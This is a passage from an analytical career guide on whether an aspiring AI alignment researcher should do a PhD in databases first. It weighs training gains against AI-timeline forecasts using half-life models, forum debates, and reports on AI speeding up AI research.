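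A common reply is that one student makes almost no difference. In one forum debate, a commenter listed what was pushing AI forward at the time: OpenAI, DeepMind, Nvidia, the Chinese government, universities all over the world, and faster computers. The commenter argued that AI would arrive a little later if OpenAI stopped, but that losing one bright PhD student would hardly change the date. They also thought that students who avoid promising ideas for fear of speeding up AI learn far less about it, and that anyone who discovers something worrying can choose not to publish it.

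Another participant agreed that students should try out their ideas but rejected the argument that one student's effect is too small to matter. One person's contribution to alignment is usually also too small to notice, so the same reasoning would imply that alignment work isn't worth doing. This participant thought the decision should depend on whether a PhD's expected good is larger than its expected harm, even if both are tiny. Keeping results private is also hard for students, who need publications to advance. The participant advised students to gain experience in other ways, such as reproducing published results and testing how well they hold up, and to avoid work that the most powerful systems depend on.

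The second commenter is right that a small harm still counts, but the benefit of training probably outweighs it for someone who really does move to alignment afterwards. Far fewer people work on alignment than on making AI more powerful, so one more researcher adds proportionally more to alignment. If someone never moves, their training does only the harm. Critch's exemption for junior researchers also depends on their moving to alignment later.

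The second commenter also thought that most machine learning PhDs barely advance capabilities, because larger general models soon make the research obsolete, as had already happened to a lot of work on adapting small language models to single tasks. This reduces the harm, but it is also a reason to doubt the degree, since a student could spend years becoming an expert in methods that nobody uses any more.

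A graduate who turns down a machine learning PhD for fear of speeding up AI would probably speed it up more by taking an ordinary engineering job at a leading AI company. The forum post *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that these companies put most of their resources into making systems work rather than making them safe, and that the work is irresponsible because nobody knows at what point the models become catastrophically dangerous.

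### How hard it is to start without a PhD

The case for direct work depends on whether the graduate can get any. Lawsen (2023), in the forum post *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, says that many paths don't require a PhD, so doing one before checking whether you can go straight into the work looks like a mistake. He doesn't rule out doing a PhD purely to build skills, but he thinks this looks worse if timelines are very short. One reason is that short timelines are more likely if today's systems only need to get bigger, and bigger systems are harder to study at a university.

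Some people go straight into AI work without finishing a PhD. The older guide *AI safety researcher career review* describes a man who got a job after preparing for the interview for six weeks, when his PhD might have taken six years. It also covers Chris Olah, who has no degree and got an internship at Google Brain after working on machine learning independently. In a comment on Gleave's essay, an OpenAI employee without an undergraduate degree described publishing papers with little mentorship and then joining the company, where a manager and other researchers gave advice. The employee warned readers not to generalise from this unusual case. Career guides don't usually feature people who prepared for six weeks and were turned down, so these examples are weak evidence of how often this route succeeds.

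One commenter in that thread thought that only universities could train good researchers on a large scale over the next few years, and called MATS impressive but tiny. A second offered to bet that companies would train many more alignment researchers than universities would, and a third added that OpenAI and Anthropic often hire people with only a bachelor's degree. But the two companies usually expect some experience in research, engineering or machine learning, which the database student may not have yet.

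Fellowships are meant for people who lack that experience. In its call for summer 2026, MATS offered twelve weeks in Berkeley, in London or online, with a mentor from an AI company, a government institute or a nonprofit. Fellows received housing, meals, $15,000, and another $12,000 for computing power. About three quarters go on to a funded extension of six to twelve months, so many fellows get nine to fifteen months of supervised safety research, in much less time than a PhD takes. People of any nationality can apply, and about half of the fellows are international. That helps people with visa problems, but it doesn't give them a long-term right to stay.

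MATS had taken 446 fellows over four years, or about 110 a year. That is few places, but MATS didn't give the number of applicants in the call, so we can't calculate the acceptance rate from it. An average rate would also be a poor guide to one person's chances, because some applicants have published papers and others are just starting. The nearest thing to a comparison is the impression of one person, Wehner, that a decent PhD programme is often easier to get into than a safety job.

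The graduate can find out more by applying. The deadline for the summer 2026 MATS fellowship was 18 January, about a month after many PhD applications close, so they could apply for both in the same winter. If MATS keeps a similar calendar, a fellow could finish the twelve weeks in August and start a PhD in the autumn, though they would have to turn down the extension or ask to start the PhD later.

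People who get neither a fellowship nor a safety job can still spend a year or two gaining experience as engineers in a company or assistants in an academic laboratory. Gleave says that assistants mostly carry out other people's ideas, but the projects usually lead to papers, and the professor can write a strong recommendation for a PhD. He recommends that those who plan to return to university keep to a strict budget and choose a job in which they can publish. A stipend feels like a massive pay cut to someone used to an industry salary, though it feels like a rise to a recent graduate.

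## How many years of training are worth their cost

Even a database PhD that goes well delays the student's alignment research by five or six years. The delay can still be worthwhile if the PhD makes the student a much better researcher and human alignment research matters for long enough afterwards.

### When an hour of work is worth most

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked how the value of an hour's work on existential risk depends on when someone does it. His reason for waiting, which he calls nearsightedness, is that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer and then find that policy mattered more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014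 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

He also gave four reasons to work early. The first is course setting, which means finding out whether people are putting their effort in the right place. A correction does more good the sooner it comes. The second is self-improvement. Ord's first example is a university degree, because someone who gets one early has more years to use it. He only counted improvements that last and need little upkeep. The third is growth, where an hour of work now produces many more hours later. Ord thought an early hour spent recruiting people to the cause could well produce a hundred.

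The last is serial depth. Some research may have stages that people can only do in order, just as builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next. Ord was least certain about this one. The business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

Ord concluded that people should favour course setting, self-improvement and growth in the following decade, and research on specific risks in the decades after that. He still wanted some research early, partly to learn whether a risk was credible and to attract academic attention.

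On this account, a database PhD has one advantage over an alignment PhD, which is that the student doesn't risk spending five years on the wrong approach to alignment. But Ord's conclusion depended on how much time he thought there was. He cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading researchers, which left 25 to 35 years. A five-year degree would have taken at most a fifth of that time. The decade he set aside for preparation ended in 2024, and his own median for transformative AI is now 2038. A student who starts in 2027 and takes the median 5.7 years would spend about half of the time between 2027 and 2038 on the degree.

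Two readers of the forum copy gave other reasons to start research sooner. One argued that people learn things from doing concrete research that they could never work out by planning, and that interesting research attracts researchers, while talk about doing research attracts people who like to talk. The other pointed out that if the field is growing, anyone who works early does a larger share of all the research completed before AI arrives. Both are reasons to doubt that little is lost by spending five years outside alignment, though neither reader tried to estimate the loss.

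### "In ten years" and "within ten years"

Gleave says it typically takes about five years to become a research lead, so training for that role looks unattractive to someone who expects transformative AI within five years. He says it looks much better to someone who expects ten, because about five years would remain for contributing.

In the comments, Tamsin Leake objected that people often confuse expecting AI in about ten years with expecting it within ten years. Someone with the first belief can study for five years and do research for five, but someone with the second has to allow for AI arriving in one year as well as in nine. As an example of the second, Leake gave a ten-year half-life, meaning an even chance that the world is doomed within ten years, and thought that someone who believes this should, depending on the exact distribution, start research as soon as possible.

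The commenter who advises against PhDs outside alignment replied that research doesn't have to be useful in every possible future. If a PhD makes someone's research three times as good, doing it for half as long may be better. The commenter also noted that a half-life is shorter than the average wait, and that transformative AI doesn't have to mean doom.

Whether Leake or the commenter is right depends on the distribution, which neither specified. The table covers three possible distributions for a five-year PhD that produces no useful alignment research. The last column shows how many times more productive the PhD would have to make the student for the two plans to be equal.

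| What the student believes | Average years of research, starting now | Average years left after the PhD | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI arrives in exactly ten years | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| AI arrives within ten years, at any time with equal chance | 5 | 1.25 | 4 |
| AI has the same chance of arriving every year, with a half-life of ten years | 14.4 | 10.2 | 1.41 |

Leake's warning is right for the second belief, because a student who is sure that AI will come within ten years needs a fourfold gain, and the commenter's gain is only threefold. It is wrong for the third belief, a ten-year half-life, which is the most natural reading of Leake's own example. Under that belief, there is a 29% chance that AI arrives before the student finishes, but also a 25% chance that it takes more than twenty years, and the possibility of such a long wait makes the training worth more than it would be with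 a fixed date.

The threefold gain is the weaker part of the reply. The commenter called it plausible because research is heavy-tailed, meaning a few researchers achieve many times as much as the typical one. But that gap doesn't show that a PhD turns a typical researcher into one of the best.

### The break-even multiplier

The student can do the same calculation for any half-life and any length of degree. The model that follows is this reference's own, and its inputs are illustrations rather than measurements.

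Suppose human alignment research has the same chance every year of ceasing to matter. Its half-life, H, is the number of years after which there is a 50% chance that it no longer matters. Research might stop mattering because AI systems do it better, because a catastrophe has happened, or because someone has solved the problem, so H is not simply a forecast of when powerful AI arrives. A degree takes D years, during which the student does no useful alignment work. Someone who starts direct work at once produces one unit of research a year for as long as research matters.

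The chance that research still matters after t years is 2^(−t/H). Summing this chance over all future years gives direct work an expected total of H/ln 2, or about 1.44H, years of research that matters. The graduate misses the first D years. Because the yearly chance that research stops mattering is constant, a graduate who finishes while it still matters can also expect 1.44H more such years. The chance of finishing in time is 2^(−D/H), so the graduate's expected total is the product of 1.44H, 2^(−D/H), and the gain from the degree. The two plans are equal when that gain is 2^(D/H), the break-even multiplier.

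| Half-life (H) | One-year master's | Two-year master's | Five-year PhD | 5.7-year PhD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 1.32 | 1.74 | 4.00 | 4.86 |
| 5 years | 1.15 | 1.32 | 2.00 | 2.20 |
| 10 years | 1.07 | 1.15 | 1.41 | 1.48 |
| 20 years | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.19 | 1.22 |

If a five-year PhD triples productivity, it is worth taking when the half-life is longer than about 3.2 years. If it multiplies productivity by 1.5, which seems more plausible, the half-life has to be longer than about 8.5 years. With a half-life of five years, a one-year master's only has to make someone 15% more productive, while a seven-year PhD has to make them 2.6 times as productive.

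A student can calculate the break-even multiplier without half-lives, by dividing 1 by the chance that research will still matter when the degree ends. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord makes a similar calculation for writing a book, which he says takes about five years to have a real effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so he expects the book to keep 80% of the value it would otherwise have. A student who thinks there is an 80% chance that alignment research will still matter when a five-year degree ends has a break-even multiplier of 1.25.

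Ord lists completing a PhD among the projects that can have large benefits, but only after some years. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce benefits, it will remain their best option about half the time after they account for AI timelines, because the best option is often several times better than the next. For a student with a mediocre PhD offer and a decent offer of direct work, the PhD doesn't have that large an advantage.

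### What moves the threshold

Most students in this position would do some alignment research during the degree. If that research is worth a fraction a of what they would have achieved in direct work over the same years, the break-even multiplier falls to 2^(D/H) − a(2^(D/H) − 1). With a five-year half-life, a five-year degree and a = 0.5, the multiplier is 1.5 instead of 2. An alignment thesis therefore reduces the gain a student needs from the degree, and if the thesis is as useful as a job in the field, a = 1 and no gain is needed.

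In the formula, alignment work is spread evenly over the degree. Gleave advises doing it later in the degree, but later work is less likely to arrive in time. A student who spends two years on databases and then three on alignment, as productively as in a job, needs a gain of about 1.48, compared with 1.4 if the same three years of alignment work were spread evenly.

Early research may also be worth more than later research. Ord wrote in 2026 that AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, and that in some cases this is a stronger reason to do direct work now than the risk of finishing training too late. If the value of a year's work falls continuously at 10% a year, the break-even multiplier for a five-year degree and a five-year half-life rises from 2 to about 3.3.

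Nearsightedness has the opposite effect. If researchers learn which questions matter as powerful AI gets closer, and a year of work therefore becomes 10% more valuable with each passing year, the same multiplier falls to about 1.2. Nobody has measured either rate. Ord emphasised nearsightedness in 2014 and neglectedness in 2026, and a student could reasonably think that both matter and roughly cancel out.

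In the model, the direct worker also starts a job on the first day. If the database student would need a year to find one, the degree replaces only four years of research, and the multiplier falls from 2 to 1.74. But some graduates never move into alignment. If only 70% do, they have to be 2.9 times as productive to make up for the rest.

Finally, the calculations so far assume that careers never end. In a finite career, time spent on a degree leaves fewer years for research. This hardly matters when the half-life is short. For someone with forty working years left, the required multiplier rises from 2 to 2.01 with a five-year half-life, and from 1.19 to 1.27 with a twenty-year half-life. Even if research were certain to matter for all forty years, a five-year degree would have to make the student 14% more productive, because it would leave only 35 years for research. A mid-career applicant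 with twenty working years left needs a multiplier of 1.64 at a ten-year half-life, compared with 1.41 for someone whose career never ended.

### What the student would have learned anyway

The right comparison for a PhD graduate is with what the same person would have become after five years in a safety job or on fellowships, although nobody can observe both outcomes. Comparing graduates with who they were when they enrolled overestimates the gain from the PhD, because people also learn in direct work.

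Suppose the half-life is five years, and someone who goes straight into direct work produces one unit a year for the first five years and two a year after that. For the PhD to match that, the graduate has to be three times as productive as they were on enrolling, an improvement that seemed more than enough in the commenter's example. That is 1.5 times as productive as the direct worker has become.

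The decision depends on how much people learn in direct work, which Gleave's readers disagreed about. One commenter thought five years as a research engineer was about as good as a PhD for gaining research skills, and probably somewhat better than most. Another doubted that mentors' time is scarce outside universities, since MATS regularly adds good mentors and some might keep advising their fellows after the programme ends. A third replied that MATS mentoring lasts only a limited time, while developing research taste probably takes years of mentoring.

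*Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* adds that the people who lead the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degree. Their example shows that a person can learn to lead research without one, but two very successful people are weak evidence of what most people would learn that way. For someone who can learn to lead research without a PhD, the gain from doing one might be close to 1 or below it.

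The answer also depends on what the graduate would do instead. Someone who would work alone, without a mentor, might learn little in five years, so most of their improvement during a PhD counts as a gain. Someone with an offer from a strong safety team has to subtract much more, because they would also have learned a lot in that job.

### How many years to stay

A student can train for less than five years. In the model, one more year of training is worthwhile if it raises later productivity by more than 2^(1/H) − 1, where H is the half-life in years. This threshold is 7% for a half-life of ten years, 15% for five years, and 32% for two and a half years.

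People probably learn more in the first year of research than in the fifth, so the table uses a productivity curve that rises quickly at first and doubles over the five years. The scores are multiples of what someone would achieve by doing direct work from the start.

| Years of training | Productivity afterwards | Score, half-life of 5 years | Score, half-life of 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
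| 1 | 1.40 | 1.22 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 1.70 | 1.29 | 1.48 |
| 3 | 1.85 | 1.22 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.95 | 1.12 | 1.48 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.41 |

With a five-year half-life, the full degree is no better than direct work, but two years of it are 29% better. With a ten-year half-life, the best time to leave is after three years, though staying to the end is not much worse. The productivity figures are invented, so the exact years are meaningless. But if learning slows down during a PhD, starting one and leaving early can be the best choice.

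A seventh-year PhD student gave much the same advice in a forum discussion about preparing for alignment work. The student recommended treating only the first couple of years as preparation and spending the rest on alignment itself, because a thesis becomes so specialised that little of what people learn late in the degree is useful elsewhere. The student's own thesis was very unlikely to help with alignment. Someone replied, half joking, that dropping out of a PhD is one of the most widely recognised credentials in the field, since it shows technical background and initiative.

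Leaving after two years looks worse if much of the gain comes from the doctorate itself, because an employer who requires one gives no credit for an unfinished one. In that case the calculation changes as the student progresses, since only the remaining years count. With three years done, two left and a five-year half-life, the student needs only a 1.32-fold gain from finishing. If the half-life now looks more like two and a half years, the student needs a 1.74-fold gain.

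### The option to leave

bilalchughtai stresses that students are free to quit. A simple example shows what that freedom might be worth if AI progress speeds up. Suppose a student thinks there is a 30% chance that AI makes human alignment research irrelevant in year 4 and a 70% chance that it does so in year 20. A year of direct work scores 1, or 1.5 after a five-year degree. A student who leaves the degree early still scores 1 per year of work.

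| Plan | AI in year 4 | AI in year 20 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct work | 4 | 20 | 15.2 |
| Five-year degree, no early exit | 0 | 22.5 | 15.75 |
| Five-year degree, leaving after year 1 if AI is coming in year 4 | 3 | 22.5 | 16.65 |

If the student can't leave early, the degree is better than direct work by less than 4%, and direct work would be better if the gain were 1.4 instead of 1.5. Being able to leave in time adds 0.9 points to the degree's value. It also raises the chance of AI in year 4 above which direct work becomes the better choice, from 38% to 71%.

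Some planners use a procedure that would hide how close this choice is. *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*, a forum post based on a few hours' thought, suggests writing down how likely you think AI is to arrive in 2027, 2032 and 2042, and what you would do if you were certain of each date. You then estimate each plan's impact, multiply it by the probability of its date, and work towards the plan with the highest result. With a gain of 1.4, the plan for year 20 is the degree, which scores 14.7 after weighting, and the plan for year 4 is direct work, which scores 1.2, so the procedure selects the degree by a wide margin. But direct work also has an impact if AI takes twenty years, and its expected score over both cases is 15.2. Students should write down the dates, as the post suggests, but then score every plan under every date.

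The exit is worth 0.9 points only if the student knows after one year which case they are in. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that uncertainty about AI timelines is very unlikely to resolve until the events are upon us. He was warning policymakers not to wait for certainty, but a student waiting for a sign to leave has the same problem. The exit is worth 0.3 points if the sign comes after three years, and nothing if it never comes. In an interview with Wiblin, Ord said he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months, which could be before a first-year student's annual review.

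A student might also quit because of a false alarm. If AI is actually twenty years away, someone who quits after one year gets 19 points instead of 22.5. Suppose that after the first year the student correctly predicts early AI half the time when it is coming, but also wrongly predicts it one time in five when it isn't. On average, quitting in response to these warnings then gains 0.45 points from the correct ones and loses 0.49 from the false ones, so the student would do slightly better to ignore them. In this example, acting on the warnings helps only if the chance of a false alarm when AI isn't coming early is less than about 37% of the chance of a correct warning when it is.

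Published forecasts may not be a good enough warning for a student deciding when to leave a degree. One reply to the post on planning across dates advised people to allow for timelines continuing to shorten, because they always had. But according to Ord, since 2023 the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a prominent forecaster who expects AI early, has moved later, while that of Ege Erdil, who expects a longer wait, has moved earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) reminded readers he had said his team would update in both directions. A student who resolved to leave whenever a respected forecaster's date moved closer might have left and then seen the date move back.

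A year of research may also count for more in one case than in the other. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note from Forethought, recommends considering both how likely each timeline is and its leverage, meaning how much a given strategy would achieve if that timeline came true. If a year of work counts double when AI is coming in year 4, direct work scores 16.4, which is more than the degree without an exit but less than the degree with a perfectly timed exit, at 17.55. But as the note's title indicates, the early case doesn't obviously deserve the extra weight.

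The forum post *A freshman year during the AI midgame* raises a similar question about a single career: how much of its author's impact will come from work now, in the "midgame", and how much from the "endgame", when people will be handling models that might be dangerous? Someone who expects most of their impact to come in the endgame gives up less by training now. But they need to have finished by then and be somewhere they can help, and a student in the third year of a database PhD would not be.

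Moving the thesis towards alignment protects a student better than planning to quit, because it doesn't depend on advance warning of AI. In the same example, if the student switches to alignment research after two years, does it as productively as in a job, and still gets the gain of 1.5 at the end, the expected score is 18.45, compared with 16.65 for a perfectly timed exit. The student will have done two years of useful work if AI arrives in year 4, and three useful years before graduating if it arrives in year 20. Even if research during the PhD is only half as productive as in a job, the score is 17.1. For the database student, asking the adviser whether the thesis can change topic after the second year may therefore be more useful than any forecast.

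## How long human alignment research is likely to matter

A five-year PhD that starts in autumn 2027 ends in autumn 2032. How much the degree has to improve the database student's alignment research depends mostly on the chance that human alignment research still matters then. Forecasters estimate when AI will reach milestones, such as doing all the work of a software engineer, but they don't estimate that chance directly. So the student has to judge which milestone would leave human researchers with nothing useful to do.

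### Forecasts up to the summer of 2026

In March 2026, Ord gave a median of 2038 for transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He gives a 10% chance that it arrives within three years and a 10% chance that it takes more than a hundred. His range is wide mainly because well-informed people disagree, and anyone with a narrow range has to assume that most of them are wrong.

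Many of those people are also unsure of their own forecasts. In the forecast that Ord reproduces, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work was 2045. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the average forecast for human-level AI fell from about 50 years away to about 5 within five years. By late July 2026, the site's median for the first general AI system was October 2032, about when the student would be graduating.

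If human alignment research stops mattering on the date of each forecaster's milestone, the break-even multiplier is about 1.3 on Ord's forecast and 1.6 on Kokotajlo's. These figures come from interpolating between the published points and adding up the expected useful years in a forty-year career. They are close, given that the two median dates are eight years apart. Kokotajlo left a 24% chance that the milestone would come after January 2037, and most of a graduate's expected useful years come from that possibility. Dividing 1 by the chance of finishing the degree before the milestone gives a little over 2 for Kokotajlo, which is too high because it assumes that the yearly chance of reaching the milestone never falls.

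Ord thinks people who work on AI risk probably undervalue projects that take five or more years to produce results. He thinks they already prepare heavily for AI arriving early, and may even be planning as if it will, though he isn't sure because nobody can see everyone's work. He asks career advisers to think about the mix of work across the community. If most safety researchers are preparing for 2028, the community loses less when one more person trains for 2035.

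The world of 2035 would also be less familiar. Ord points out that large language models did not exist nine years before he wrote, and the leading companies and core techniques could change as much again. He is therefore less keen on work tailored to today's world if AI takes that long. This slightly strengthens the database student's case for enrolling, because some of the alignment research they would miss might be out of date by then.

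In the July interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord still thought transformative AI was likely a decade away and that AI self-improvement might not work. New evidence on self-improvement came out four months later.

### METR's assessment and the forecasts that followed

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal test scores, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

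The team measured progress with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The team was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

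The estimate is less certain than its interval suggests. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders can't check how the team reached its conclusions.

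Five days later, the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, moved its dates much closer. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, meaning AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their forecast for 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much.

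The group's forecasts had moved before, though less sharply. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI that a leading company would value more than all its human software engineers. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the group's dates only slightly. Halstead then gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, if AI developed as fast as was technically feasible. Anyone who chose a degree based on his August forecast would have had to reconsider within three months.

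The November dates came from several methods. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extending the speed-ups that staff reported gave mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does gave late 2027. These estimates all rely heavily on about a year of data from one company, so they don't independently confirm one another. In August, the AI Futures Project recorded that Kokotajlo had also been reassured by the agreement of three methods. At that time, his version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that the group inferred from METR's results in November.

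Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, thinks some people overreacted. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, but not far below. If nobody slows down, he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam disagrees more fundamentally. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real research is messy. OpenAI has published data on the length of the tasks its AI can complete in the company's own work, measured by the time a person would need. At an 80% success rate, that length grew far more slowly between June and October than the best-known forecasts implied. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has not published the same detail, so he and METR might both be right about different companies or different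 kinds of work.

The student has to weigh a forecast that changed by years in one week against criticism that draws mainly on other companies' data, and ignoring either would be a mistake. A reasonable student could see a substantial chance that human research loses its importance within two years and a good chance that it stays important into the 2040s.

### What a date in 2027 would mean for the student

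The chance that human alignment research will stop mattering very soon only slightly weakens the case for a degree, because an early end would also leave almost no time for direct work. Suppose there is a 50% chance that this research stops mattering at the end of 2027, and that otherwise it has a half-life of ten years from September 2027. In the early case, a person who starts direct work that September gets four useful months, and a student gets none. Across both cases, the break-even multiplier for a five-year PhD is 1.45, compared with 1.41 without the early case.

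The multiplier is higher if the early date falls partway through the degree. It rises to 1.74 if the same 50% chance is placed at the end of 2030, and to 1.9 if it is placed just before graduation. The student should therefore consider how likely alignment research is to stop mattering between 2028 and 2032.

This calculation treats every month as equally valuable. If work in the last months of 2027 were worth ten times as much as later work, the multiplier would be about 2 even with the earliest date. The calculation also starts in September 2027. A graduate who believes the November forecasts would lose more by waiting for term to start than by choosing the wrong plan after that. They could spend the months before term on an alignment project, whatever they decide about the PhD.

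Mowshowitz warns against plans that assume more time than a 2027 timeline might allow, and against plans that depend on that timeline being right. Someone who turns down a funded PhD and lives on savings for a year of urgent work would need a way to continue if 2028 turned out to be an ordinary year.

### How much research AI already does

Human alignment research could also stop mattering without a catastrophe, if AI becomes better at it. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can make progress on "deep learning and alignment" by March 2028, when the student would have been enrolled for about six months. OpenAI says it is making strong progress, but its target is weaker evidence than a measurement of what its AI can do.

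Anthropic said in September 2026 that its AI model, Claude, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to decide which tasks counted as led by Claude. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July.

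In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, tries to calculate how much AI must be helping each researcher. She starts from the estimate that AI has doubled the pace of progress. Some progress comes from more computing power for training, which AI hasn't sped up, so better algorithms must be arriving two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important and only labour increases, it has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she guesses that the figure is now about ten.

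She calls this very uncertain, but it is close to the figure of about 12 that Anthropic employees gave in informal polls. People judge their own productivity poorly, and the employees polled were using the company's best unreleased model.

If alignment researchers inside AI companies get anything like the same help from unreleased models, which universities don't have, the student gives up more alignment research with each year at a university than they used to. However, alignment research has fewer problems with clear answers than the work METR measured, so the models may help alignment researchers less.

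METR found that human researchers remained in control, although it saw signs that fully autonomous AI contributions would soon play a larger role. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a reply in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

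### Whether automation makes the training worth less or more

This evidence could mean that AI devalues skills that take people a long time to learn. A database PhD teaches students to build a large system, measure it carefully and write up the results. AI is already strongest at this kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that, by the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time on software tasks that take people years or even decades. The forecast covers only tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, and the tasks AI could complete 90% of the time would be ones that take people hours or days. Still, a student who enrols in 2027 to become a better engineer may graduate with a skill that AI supplies at almost no cost.

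Easier engineering may instead make good judgement more valuable. When one person can direct many AI agents, that person's choice of question affects how useful all their work is. Mowshowitz reports that many people see research taste as the main thing humans still contribute. In the AI Futures Project's model, a top researcher's taste is worth about four times a median researcher's. Halstead also thinks AI's reasoning and alignment could become the bottleneck in automated coding. If so, companies would need people who can tell when an AI's result is wrong, and in alignment few tests can settle that.

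But AI may acquire taste too. Halstead mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" at research taste, though the test used only questions whose answers the testers could verify. When Lifland and colleagues adjusted their model to fit METR's findings, it typically put AI's taste in September 2026 at the level of a median researcher. If that is right, the student would have to become an unusually good researcher by 2032, not just an average one.

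Even a superhuman AI researcher wouldn't necessarily make human researchers useless. The definition compares AI working alone with people working without AI, so people might still improve the results by working with it. How long they could do so is unclear, since the AI would also be helping to build its successor.

Both readings could be right at different times, if judgement becomes more valuable for a few years and then loses its value. The student benefits only if some of those valuable years come after 2032. If they all fall between 2027 and 2031, the benefit goes to people who already have good judgement, including researchers who finished their doctorates years ago.

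AI might also shorten research training. If AI agents cut the time to test an idea from Gleave's six months to one month, a person working alone could test sixty ideas in five years instead of ten ideas. Mentors would still be useful for explaining why an idea failed, but students would depend less on them to predict which ideas will work. A student could then learn more of what a PhD teaches in the first two years, or outside a university, which would weaken the case for staying all five years.

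### What a slowdown would change

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

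Little of this has yet limited anyone. METR's team was still at Anthropic measuring the acceleration when Amodei made his appeal. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that in late November OpenAI published how much its models had improved at predicting text during training, and proposed that companies use this measure to pace themselves. A shared measure would make a limit easier to enforce, but companies would still have to agree on the limit.

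A slowdown in AI progress would lengthen the time in which human research matters, but a short one would help the direct worker more than the student. Suppose that AI would make human research irrelevant four years after the student enrols, and that each year of research after a five-year degree is worth 1.5 years without one. A two-year pause would move the date to year six. The direct worker would gain two more years of useful research, while the student would graduate with one year left, worth 1.5. In this example, the pause would have to last eleven years for the degree to match direct work.

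A lasting slowdown would help the student more. If regulation halved the yearly chance that research stops mattering, a five-year half-life would become ten years, and the break-even multiplier would fall from 2 to 1.41. But the student would need to expect the rules to hold for a decade or more, and current proposals mostly cover the next few years.

Alignment research would probably also be worth more during a pause in AI development than before or after it. A pause would be meant to let people solve safety problems before AI systems advanced further, and companies might decide how to use the extra time based on what researchers found. A student in the second year of a database PhD could help only by switching topics or taking leave, so it would be worth asking the prospective adviser about both before accepting the offer.

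## Whether research skill carries over to alignment

The break-even multiplier measures only productivity in alignment. A database PhD will almost certainly make the student a better database researcher, but if none of that improvement carried over, the degree would not be worth the delay, whatever the half-life. The student therefore needs to know which parts of the training alignment researchers also use.

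### Five things a degree teaches

Technical knowledge depends most on the subject. The database student will learn how to store records for fast retrieval and divide them among many machines. An alignment researcher needs to know how neural networks learn and what others have already tried. According to *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, people who lead experimental research need strong knowledge of both machine learning and alignment, while contributors can manage with moderate knowledge of alignment.

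The student may be able to close that gap fairly quickly. The same guide quotes Anthropic's view in 2022 that long coding experience is the hard part and that "ML is the easy bit, we can teach that". It also rates universities as generally poor places to learn machine learning engineering, because few students are excellent engineers and advisers rarely put much effort into teaching it. Someone who has spent five years building a working database system might be a better engineer than some machine learning graduates but know less about what to build.

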